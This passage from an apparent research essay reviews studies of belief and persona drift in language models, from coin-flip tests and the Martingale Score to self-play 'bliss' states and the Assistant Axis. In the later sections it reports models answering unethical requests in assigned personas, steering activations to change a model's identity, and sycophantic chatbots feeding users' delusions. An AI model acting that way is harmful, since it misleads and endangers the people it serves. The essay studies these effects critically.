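That conclusion is reasonable for prediction, but it does little to rule out drift. A model that assigns 52.8% whenever the Bayesian assigns 50% has a gap of about 0.002 bits. That 2.8-point error is more than five times the minimum needed to shift average belief by 50 points over 100 words, if the errors are all in the same direction, and we can't tell from the average gap whether they are.

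### A biased prior and correct updates

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. According to *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), it shows that language models can follow Bayesian updating when they see many coin flips, despite starting with a biased prior.

The number of flips matters because a prior loses influence as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model expects heads 70% of the time, as firmly as if it had already seen ten flips. If half of the flips it then sees are heads, it should expect heads 60% of the time after ten flips and 50.2% after 1,000.

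These updates are all correct, but the same model's average prediction would stay at 70% if it wrote the flips itself. This result is compatible with that of Falck and colleagues because it concerns how models respond to outside data, while theirs concerns what models do with data they generate themselves. A chatbot could learn quickly and correctly who its user is and still drift when it writes alone.

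### Answering the same question many times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply predictive resampling to ordinary multiple-choice questions, a more typical task for a language model than generating coin tosses. They give the model a question and tell it to write a long list of answers, one letter per line, with each letter drawn at random from its own probabilities for the options. Before each new letter, they read the probability of every option directly from the network. They generate many such lists and average these probabilities at each position.

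With Llama-3.1-8B and a question from a test of common-sense reasoning, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The coin tests showed the opposite pattern, with failures appearing in long runs but not short ones. One likely reason is that the coin tests began with at least 20 observations in the prompt, while these lists of answers began with none, so the first few answers changed the context much more.

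Kim and colleagues show the size of the drift in charts but don't give a figure for it. Their accuracy results give a rough idea of how much the whole procedure changes the model's answers. On the common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its most frequent answer over long lists. Some of this drop may come from the unusual instructions, which affect even the first answer, so it doesn't measure drift alone.

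The instructions also complicate the interpretation because they require each answer to be independent of earlier lines. A model that followed them perfectly would give the same probabilities at every position and pass the test without any updating, while one that started with its favourite answer and then added variety to make the list look random would fail. Early drift might therefore reflect how well the model imitates random sampling more than what it believes about the question.

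Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a level average doesn't establish the martingale property. The average share in an attracting urn also levels off, even though the share tends to return to the same value after every chance deviation. They therefore also compare the prediction for the next answer with the average prediction several answers later, starting from the same partial list. This is a better test, but they chose the partial lists from the five most likely ones at each length. A pull back towards the usual answers should be strongest after an unusual start, so the test would be less likely to reveal it.

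Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, answer seeding, they ask the plain question separately one or five times and put the answers at the start of the list. Five such answers greatly reduced the early drift. They argue that seeding leaves the model's average final belief unchanged, because the seeds come from the model itself. But the seeds come from a different prompt, without the instruction to write a list, and the law they rely on holds only if the seeds are drawn with the probabilities the list prompt would give. On the common-sense questions, five seeds raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, which is also the accuracy of asking directly, so the seeds seem to have moved the final belief, as any text from outside the list can.

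The second remedy is extra training that penalises the model when its early predictions differ from its later ones. The later predictions serve as fixed targets, so the training moves the early predictions towards them. This reduced the measured drift further in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining it with seeding worked best.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a small enough penalty implies approximately martingale behaviour, but the guarantee is loose. Even if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between early and late predictions is at most 0.01 nats, an answer's probability can shift by up to 7 percentage points.

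Less drift didn't always mean better-calibrated answers, and the paper notes that internal consistency doesn't ensure accuracy. A model that repeated one wrong answer with complete certainty would show no drift. If developers applied the same training to personas, it could remove drift by making the model start as the character it would otherwise have become.

In a preliminary extension, Kim and colleagues had the larger OLMo-3.1-32B write a series of separate solutions to mathematics and science problems. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that roughly represents its content, then averaged these lists over many runs. The averages changed most at the beginning and then steadied. This suggests that early drift isn't limited to lists of single letters, though similar averages could hide large changes in what the individual solutions say.

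### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. If the model's opinion grows stronger during this process, the change comes from words sampled from its own predictions. Apart from the subject matter, this is very similar to a model becoming more committed to a character because of its own earlier lines.

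He and colleagues tested whether this happens in a predictable direction. They used forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a score from 0 to 1 for the belief expressed at each step. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

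The slope M is the Martingale Score. For an exact Bayesian it should be zero, because the starting belief should not help predict which way the belief will move. If M is 0.075, the expected change (final minus starting belief) is 0.03 higher for a belief that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.4.

A positive slope usually suggests lock-in. If the fitted line crosses zero at 0.5, beliefs above 0.5 tend to rise and beliefs below it tend to fall. With a slope of 0.075, the average distance from 0.5 grows by 7.5% at each step, so a belief of 0.60 would reach about 0.71 after ten steps. A negative slope suggests attraction to a middle value.

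The Martingale Score tests for only one kind of violation. It uses the slope and ignores the constant, so it can miss a uniform pull towards a particular answer or character. If every belief rose by 0.05 regardless of where it started, the slope would be zero and the score would look perfect despite the obvious drift.

He et al. tested six models with no system prompt (standing instructions given before the question), with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told the model to hold on to its initial view. They also had two copies of the same model debate. The table averages their published slopes, keeping negative slopes negative.

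| Type of question | Chain of thought: average slope | Positive settings | Debate: average slope | Positive settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 settings across six models, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For settings without a system prompt, He and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.075 per step. The 18 such settings with chain of thought average 0.072. The debates on forecasting questions showed no clear sign of lock-in, since two thirds of the slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

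The three negative slopes with chain of thought all come from paper decisions in which the system prompt told the model to stick to its first view. That instruction should have made the slope more positive, yet the steepest of the three, at −0.149, is further from zero than any other chain-of-thought slope for paper decisions. Either the models responded to the instruction in an unexpected way or the judge's scores reflected something besides commitment to the first view. He and colleagues give the average for paper decisions as 0.086, but the published slopes average to that only if the negative ones are counted as positive.

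### Errors in the measured starting belief

The starting belief appears on both sides of the regression, so random errors in measuring it push the slope below zero even when beliefs haven't changed. Suppose the judge scores an opening at 0.7 when the belief expressed is really 0.6. If the belief stays the same and the next score is accurate, the belief appears to fall by 0.1. An opening scored too low produces an apparent rise.

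To see by how much, let V be the variance of the true starting beliefs across questions and E the variance of the judge's errors in measuring them. Let C be the covariance between the errors in the first and second scores, which is positive if the judge tends to make the same mistake twice. If the errors are unrelated to the true beliefs and to how they change, then in a large sample the slope will be close to:

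(M × V − E + C) / (V + E)

For example, suppose the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. A reasoner with a true slope of zero would get a score of about −0.06, and a measured slope of 0.072 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.14. If the judge makes exactly the same error both times, C equals E and the negative bias disappears. Ordinary noise therefore can't easily explain why so many slopes are positive, and it may make the effect look smaller than it is.

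However, a systematic error could produce a positive slope. Writers often state an opinion cautiously at first and more plainly later. If the judge rates the cautious openings 7% closer to 0.5 than it should and rates the later statements correctly, the slope will be about 0.075 even though no belief has changed. Because the score covers each step of reasoning, the caution would have to keep fading from one step to the next for this explanation to work. That seems possible in a short chain of thought but less likely in a long one.

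He et al. compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three other models and two human evaluators and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. The human checks covered only 20 and 18 problems. The high correlations show that the judges rank beliefs in a similar order, but the judges may still share a tendency to read cautious language as real doubt.

The score was also related to accuracy on forecasting questions, where settings with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. He and colleagues didn't find this relationship for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy to serve as correct answers. They describe the link in forecasting as causal, but a correlation across models, prompts and reasoning methods can't establish that, because a model that is bad at forecasting might have steeper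 slopes for other reasons.

### From coins and opinions to speakers

Inferring a coin's bias from a sequence of 0s and 1s is a simple version of inferring a speaker's habits from text. The failures on long runs show that a network's own output can move its average prediction even when the correct calculation is easy and the prompt describes the situation exactly. It is reasonable to expect some failures with characters too, because their habits are more complicated and no prompt describes them fully.

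The direction of those failures, such as a preference for writing 1, is no evidence of whether a model prefers villains to helpful assistants. Some may not be errors of inference, because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens and a model can make mistakes in putting them together. A model that updates correctly on coin tosses might still fail to do so with characters. In Cui and Yu's experiments, some models behaved like simple copiers when they predicted coin tosses but not when they predicted lifespans.

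Opinions are closer to personas, but an opinion can drift while the persona stays the same. Suppose that people who begin an essay 60% confident in a claim end it, on average, 70% confident, because most of them look for arguments on their own side. A language model that had learned this pattern perfectly would write essays with the same drift, so its Martingale Score would be positive even if it assigned all its probability to one kind of writer from the first line.

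In that case the bias belongs to the character, and the network is predicting the character correctly. He et al. measured the beliefs expressed in the text, so their results don't distinguish this from a network that gives its own arguments too much weight. A network that overweights its own words should become too certain whichever character it is writing, whereas one that imitates stubborn people could write as an open-minded character for a long time without becoming stubborn.

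## Models generating text without a human

When a model writes alone from a short prompt, almost every word comes from its own predictions, which is close to the situation the martingale proof describes. Researchers have let models continue articles and stories by themselves, and have had copies of a model talk to each other.

### How predictable a model finds its own text

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is, and it can be tracked along the length of a text. If a model's probabilities exactly matched those of human writing, its own texts would be a fair sample of human texts. Its average entropy at the hundredth or thousandth word would then be the same whether the preceding text was its own or a person's. If the two averages differ, the model's texts as a group have become different from the human ones.

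If a model infers a steady speaker, its text should become more predictable as it goes on. In the A/B example, the marker word starts with a probability of 0.60, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. After one word, the average entropy is 0.93 bits. Once the speaker's identity is certain, entropy is 0.72 bits for A and 0.88 for B, for an average of 0.79. Entropy is a dome-shaped function of the probabilities, so it falls on average even though the average belief stays at 0.6.

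The first measurements on neural language models showed that the models predicted their own text less well than human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported perplexity, which converts entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely next words. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations. Perplexity was also higher on generated text for the three other models tested, with the smallest increase being from 28.1 to 34.7.

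Braverman and colleagues also proved that accurate word-by-word prediction doesn't rule this out, because in the worst case the error in entropy can grow with the square root of the text's length. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts human text perfectly, except that before each word it has a 0.1% chance of slipping into gibberish and never recovering. On human text, this fault raises its average loss by about 0.0014 bits per word, which would be very hard to notice. But when the model writes alone, 63% of its texts have turned into gibberish by word 1,000.

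Much larger models have the same problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution and let it write up to 1,024 more. At each position, they averaged the entropy over 5,000 generations and compared it with the model's average surprisal on human text. Surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text rose.

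Making the model bigger narrowed the gap between entropy and surprisal only a little on prose. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.13 on prose and −0.35 on code. At those rates, a model 100 times larger would still have 55% of the gap on prose and 20% on code. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the gap on prose barely changed with size.

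Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. A model has to leave some probability for rare words, so it occasionally writes one it has barely learned to continue, and the text then goes off course. Prose has a long tail of rare words, and larger training sets keep adding new ones, so the chance of drawing a barely known word falls slowly. Code has a shorter tail. A simple model of this process predicts exponents of 0.09 and −0.10 for the two kinds of prose and −0.33 for code, fairly close to the measured ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they need more than three data sets to establish the relationship.

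Most people use post-trained models, often at a temperature below 1. Post-training and lower temperature both reduce entropy, which makes text incoherent when it is too high and repetitive when it is too low. The temperature at which a model's entropy on its own text matched its surprisal on human text was similar for models of every size. Instruction tuning sometimes lowered entropy too far, leaving the largest models with less entropy on their own text than surprisal on human text. Both methods also made human text more surprising to the model, so its output was steadier but covered less of the variety in what people write.

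Cao and colleagues prove that this drawback can be avoided in principle. Their method lowers a word's probability if the text likely to follow it is unusually unpredictable. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate word, so nobody could realistically run it.

These results mean that an observer who expects human text assigns the wrong probabilities to a model's words, and that the error usually grows as a base model keeps writing. If the observer's list of possible speakers includes a rambling or incoherent writer, the observer will probably come to think that writer more likely. But the observer can't identify a persona from entropy alone. A villain and a saint can be equally unpredictable, so a model could drift from one to the other without any change in entropy. It could also produce more and more odd words that all the speakers on the list use equally often,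 which would raise entropy without making any of them more likely.

The average over 5,000 generations also hides differences between them. Suppose ordinary text has an entropy of 3 bits per word and gibberish has 8. A half-bit rise in the average could mean that every text had become slightly less predictable, or that one in ten had turned into gibberish and the rest had not changed.

### Copies of a model in conversation

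Self-play, in which a model writes every turn of a conversation, provides evidence about particular characters. It resembles self-sampling, except that when two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each receives the other's messages where a user's messages normally go. An Assistant wrote those messages, but the copy receiving them would predict the kind of text a user writes.

This difference can cause drift even if every update is exact, just as the experimenter's distressed messages moved belief towards the flattering companion. Suppose a copy assigns a 15% probability to receiving a gushing message, and receiving one raises its probability that its own character is a mystic. If its partner sends gushing messages 70% of the time because training rewarded warmth, that probability will rise on average.

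An early experiment found that assigned personas fade when two copies of a language model talk to each other. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a short program, such as one that detects French, to score from 0 to 1 how well the reply followed the assigned persona. The average score over 200 conversations fell steadily. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen. The assigned persona also faded with GPT-3.5, and when the partner had no persona.

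Li and colleagues attribute the fading to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In 12 conversations, they tracked the share of weight that one attention head (one of the many units that do the weighing) in the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the instructions. The share stayed roughly level within a reply, then dropped sharply by the next one. They argue that the instructions lose influence as their share falls, an effect they call attention decay.

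To test the idea, they built a method that increases attention to the instructions as the model writes. It preserved the persona and reduced general performance less than two alternatives did. This is consistent with their explanation, but more attention to the instructions would probably strengthen the persona even if something else had weakened it.

The level stretches are more relevant to self-sampling than the drops, because they occur while the model is continuing its own reply. The share of attention on the instructions falls between replies, when the partner's message enters the text. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction and treat the partner's messages as unfamiliar text from outside. If they are right about the cause, the model drifted from its character because of the partner's words rather than its own. They also used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90%, so even the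 words within a reply weren't sampled from the model's exact predictions.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In the best-known case of self-play drift, neither model was assigned a persona. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, describes conversations between two copies of the model given an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then began to thank each other profusely and use spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

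The 90–100% figure applies only to the talk about consciousness. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies it to the whole progression, but the card gives no figure for the spiritual ending, only "most".

Anthropic also counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. Some of the other averages are misleading. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, but only 16.5% of conversations contained it, and one conversation contained 2,725, about 91% of the total.

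When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage. That stage may therefore depend partly on forcing a finished conversation to continue. Few human conversations go on for 20 turns after both people have said goodbye, so a model would have little relevant training text for that situation.

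Later Claude models reach different end states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an independent summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same kind of test, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The table lists the end states the summary highlights.

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss: affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emojis | 32% |
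| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exchanges of single emojis | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

The bliss ending is absent from the 4.5 generation onwards, so models from one company, tested in much the same way, settle into different patterns. This suggests that training determines the ending and that models reading their own output do not generally drift towards mysticism. Exchanging single emojis is also more like getting stuck repeating one word than like having a character, which fits the finding that instruction tuning can make a model's text too predictable.

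The numbers also depend on how researchers count. In the earlier test, 90–100% of Claude Opus 4's conversations touched on consciousness, while in the later test it was the main topic in about 35%. The opening prompts may also have differed.

One explanation of the bliss pattern is that small biases build up. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and the resulting character is "kind of a hippie" with a slight tendency to talk about spirituality. When two copies talk, each responds to the other's tendency, and the effect accumulates. The essay compares this to asking an AI to recreate its own picture repeatedly.

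This explanation is arithmetically possible. For an observer's average belief that the persona is a mystic to rise from 0.05 to 0.95 over 30 turns, the probabilities of whole messages have to be off by at least 3 percentage points per turn. At 200 words per turn, that is only 0.015 percentage points per word. The bias could therefore be far too small to notice in any one word, but it would be noticeable in whole messages.

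The comparison with pictures is less exact. An AI that copies only its latest picture no longer has access to the earlier ones, like a learner in a chain, and can gradually lose all trace of the original. A copy of Claude in conversation still has access to the whole exchange, including its sober opening. The bias can continue to dominate only if it outweighs all that earlier text or the text reinforces it.

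In *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer asked two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, about the pattern and described the copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". But any model that reads its own output is in a feedback loop, including an exact Bayesian whose average belief never moves, so a feedback loop alone doesn't explain why the copies so often ended up in the same place.

### Debates between copies

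Ko and Geiping looked for such endpoints in a wider range of models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Nemotron. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. One copy was told to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Claude Opus 4.5 had only ten turns, to save money. They used another network to convert each message into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its content and style. They then subtracted the topic's average, which left mainly the way each model talked about it.

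On their charts, the conversations start in the same region and then separate, with each model heading towards its own. But the starting point is probably the scripted opening message, which was the same for all the models. The variation between topics at the first turn is identical to four decimal places for six of the eight models in the analysis, which would be very unlikely if the models had written the text themselves. If so, the models could already have differed in their first replies.

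The main measure of separation is also weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping calculate the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of the nearest other model. They divide this by the first model's spread, which is the average squared distance of its final messages from their centre. They interpret any score above 1 as separation, and the eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08.

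A score below 1 is impossible, however. The average squared distance between two groups is the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each group:

score = (distance between centres² + spread of A + spread of B) / spread of A

If two models' final messages had the same distribution, their centres and spreads would match and the score would be 2. Four of the eight models score below 2.

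By the published numbers, the models still end up in different places on average. The squared distance between the centres for Grok 4.1 and its nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash, is about 0.10, while chance variation across 20 topics would produce about 0.02. But Grok's spread is 0.31, so its final messages vary much more from topic to topic than its centre differs from Gemini's. When the researchers group the final messages by model, the grouping scores only 0.07 on a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1.

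Most of these regions are too broad to call a single end state. For five of the eight models, the messages varied more between topics at the last turn than at the first. If a model reached the same state regardless of topic, this variation would shrink, as it did for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. Ko and Geiping acknowledge that the endpoints still depend on the topic and use "attractor" in this loose sense.

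In one control, they gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant". The models still separated, so the instruction to argue wasn't the cause. The general pattern also held when they changed the network that converts messages into numbers. They repeated some debates three times with different random seeds, and the conversations returned to similar regions. Three repeats are too few to say much about the average, though. If 80% of runs from one start ended in one style and 20% in another, all three repeats would still end the same way about half the time.

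To describe the endpoints in words, Ko and Geiping had another language model score the messages for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself much more than the other models. Across all the conversations, including those between different models, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rebuttals and cautious wording became less common.

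The growing agreement is a one-way change, and it happened even though the copies were instructed to hold opposite views. But human debates might also become friendlier over 20 turns, and a model that had learned this correctly would show the same rise. The transcripts would need to be compared with human debates, much as Cao and colleagues used a human comparison for entropy.

When the copies had neutral roles, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposals, with Grok more favourable and Claude Haiku less so. Their opinions didn't become steadily more extreme, which is evidence against lock-in in these conversations.

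Ko and Geiping also paired different models. Claude Haiku's final messages moved about 27% of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano's moved about 67%. A style that looks stable when a model talks to itself can shift a lot with a different partner. An exact Bayesian's average belief could move too, because the partner's words come from another model.

### The starting belief

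Most conversations can end in the same persona without attraction, meaning a pull towards that persona from any starting point. An exact Bayesian that began 95% sure of a persona would end with it in about 190 of 200 conversations, and its belief, averaged over conversations, would stay at 95%. The share of conversations that end in a persona is evidence of drift only if it differs from that persona's probability at the start.

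For Claude Opus 4, the starting belief may have been high. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, which an exact Bayesian would be unlikely to produce unless it had started with a probability of at least about 98.5% that the word would appear. Such a high starting probability is plausible, because the copies turned to the subject quickly. In the system card's example conversation, the first message already suggests discussing "our experiences as AI models". Two AI systems with complete freedom and no task are a familiar scene in fiction, and a model could reasonably expect them to talk about their own minds.

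The spiritual ending is harder to judge, because it came later and the card doesn't give a starting probability. The model's own forecast wouldn't help, because it would match the share of runs that end that way even if the model were faulty. The starting probability has to come from an observer who reads the opening with a fixed description of each speaker.

In Anthropic's alignment tests, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and the model still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one of them, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with short lines of Buddhist-style verse. The limit on how often an unlikely character can take over applies here. Suppose an observer with the right probabilities was at least 95% sure of the mystic by the end of the conversations that reached the bliss state. An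 exact Bayesian sampling from itself would then have to start with a probability of at least 0.13 × 0.95, or about 12%, for the mystic. That seems far too high for a conversation about a criminal network.

This still doesn't prove a fault in the model's inference, because an auditor wrote half of each conversation and may have steered it. Conversations with simulated users have the same problem. But a high starting belief is a less convincing explanation here than it is for the open-ended conversations.

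The starting belief also depends on the observer's list of possible speakers. The model might represent Claude as a single character who begins curious, grows grateful and becomes rapturous if nobody ends the conversation. An observer who listed "curious assistant" and "mystic" as separate speakers would see belief move steadily from the first to the second, even if the model gave all its probability to one speaker throughout.

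## Conversations with users

In a conversation with a user, the martingale property covers only the model's replies. The user's messages can shift the average belief about the speaker, even if the model does exact Bayesian inference. So if a chatbot's character changes in the same direction in one conversation after another, we need to know how much of the change came from the users.

### A scale for the Assistant

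In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a chatbot's character through its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. They used the open-weight chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out the answers that didn't play the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers to get a vector, or long list of numbers, for each role.

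They did the same for the Assistant, using neutral instructions or none. The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the roles the model fully played. Projecting a new reply's activations onto this axis gives one number for how Assistant-like they are.

A separate analysis supports the choice of axis. In all three models, the role vectors differed most along a similar direction, with figures such as ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant sat close to the consultants' end. Moving activations along the axis also changes behaviour. Qwen normally gives its own name even when told to act as a debugger, but after the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical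 prose, similar to the end of some self-play conversations.

### Which conversations moved the models

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. Each simulated user received a backstory and a topic in one of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, or philosophical discussion about AI. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain and averaged the projections at each turn.

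In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further towards the role-playing end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. A model's context includes its own earlier replies in coding conversations too, so having them there isn't enough to move it out of the Assistant's usual range.

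Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant persona. Emotional disclosures moved them away from it, as did demands that the model describe its inner experience, such as "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

The simulated users may have changed too. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model played the user in 100 conversations while the assistant's side followed a recorded transcript. By an internal measure, the simulator became less user-like as the conversations went on. A long conversation with a simulated user may therefore gradually become more like self-play. Lu and colleagues checked the transcripts by hand and used three simulators to reduce the influence of any one simulator, but they acknowledge that a study with real people is still needed.

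### The latest message and the previous position

Lu and colleagues then looked at what determines a model's position on the axis. They converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the reply that followed each message. R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77. For predicting the change from the previous reply's position, R² was only 0.10. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position.

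In one of the case studies, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. Questions about the broker's past kept the projection low, but requests for explanations raised it back into the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests. This counts against the idea that drift simply accumulates. If every reply in character were evidence that pushed the model further, a request for a checklist would hardly change its position after ten confessional replies.

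The regression is weaker evidence than the case study because it pools the domains, each of which supplies at most 4,500 messages per model from three simulated users. Suppose replies average 10 on the axis in coding conversations and 0 in therapy-like ones, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group. If the groups are the same size, a prediction based only on the topic has an R² of 25 / (25 + 16) = 0.61. That R² would be the same even if, within the therapy-like conversations, the model's position depended entirely on its own earlier replies.

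R² for changes can also be low when there is a steady drift. Suppose therapy-like conversations move away from the Assistant by 1 unit per turn, coding conversations don't move, and random variation in each change has a standard deviation of 3. The topic then accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the changes, even though the therapy-like conversations move 14 units on average over 14 changes.

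If a model's position depended only on the latest message and successive messages were unrelated, the previous message would affect the change in position as much as the latest one does. R² for the change would then be half of R² for the position, or about 0.27 to 0.39, rather than 0.10. The lower figure makes sense if neighbouring messages resemble each other, in which case a model could stay far from the Assistant for many turns simply because the user keeps sending the same kind of message.

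If a model's reply turns mystical, the user's next message will probably be about mysticism, so a regression on that message would attribute to the user a change that the model began. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a similar loop over 100 rounds, with a Bayesian user who starts out 50% confident in a false claim. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never becomes 99% confident in it. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear can make the user that confident, because the user's next messages reinforce its influence.

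Chat logs from real people contain parts of this loop. The participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had been harmed during their conversations, and their chatbots had often encouraged their grandiose views of themselves. Affectionate and intimate talk was associated with extremely long conversations. An average over long chats would therefore overrepresent such talk, even if no single chat had drifted.

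The other difficulty is that no formula converts a projection onto the axis into the probability that the Assistant is speaking. Even a score that depended only on that probability could drift on average while the probability did not. Style also affects the projection. A request for rougher, more ironic text lowers it, although an assistant who writes ironically when asked is still the Assistant. The models also answered harmful questions more often after playing a demon than after playing an angel, although the two lie about equally far from the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, and doesn't claim that it is the one direction that represents the Assistant.

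### Assigned personas over a hundred rounds

A researcher can write the user's messages in advance so that they don't depend on the model's replies. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Every model received the same messages for more than 100 rounds, once in each character and once with no character assigned. One script was an interview about the character's life and tastes. The other consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model test questions at each one.

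The characters faded with both scripts, but more with the ordinary requests. On a personality test, the models' scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character. By the last round, software found 41% fewer groups of words that distinguished a model playing a character from the same model without one. The models also refused more harmful requests as the dialogue went on. The characters faded less in larger models, but they faded even in the largest. Every dialogue fitted inside the model's context window, so the instructions to play the character were still there at the end.

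Here models moved towards the Assistant, but in the therapy-like conversations they moved away from it, so models don't drift towards the same character in all long conversations. The result also goes against the common expectation that personas reinforce themselves, since a hundred replies written as Lestat should then have strengthened the Lestat persona.

An exact Bayesian's persona could fade in this way too. Suppose each ordinary request is only 10% more likely in a conversation with an assistant than in one with a vampire. A hundred such requests multiply the odds on the assistant by about 14,000, which could outweigh a strong instruction at the start. On average, the model's own replies would not offset this. This explanation works less well for the interviews, since a question about a vampire's favourite book is hardly evidence for an assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest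 that the growing text dilutes the effect of the instructions, so the model reverts to its default behaviour.

The researchers compared the scripts using the same models, characters and settings, and the difference remained after they allowed for the length of the text, so the kind of question must have caused some of the fading. It is harder to say how much the model's own words contributed, because the researchers ran every model at a temperature of 0. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next word, which isn't self-sampling, and low temperatures can favour the Assistant.

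### Text that the model was given

Other experiments measure opinions instead of characters. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after a long task. In some tasks, two models debated for ten rounds or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the figure on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed.

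| Task | Who wrote the added text | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The model and its opponent | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Persuasion with facts | The model and its persuader | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Reading | Human authors | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Web research | Human authors, and the model in its notes | 1.7% | 10.6% |

The gap between debate and reading does not isolate the effect of the model's own words. The debates were about moral dilemmas and safety, while the reading was about politics, and an opponent who argues back differs from a book in many ways. Even in the debates, another model wrote half of the added text.

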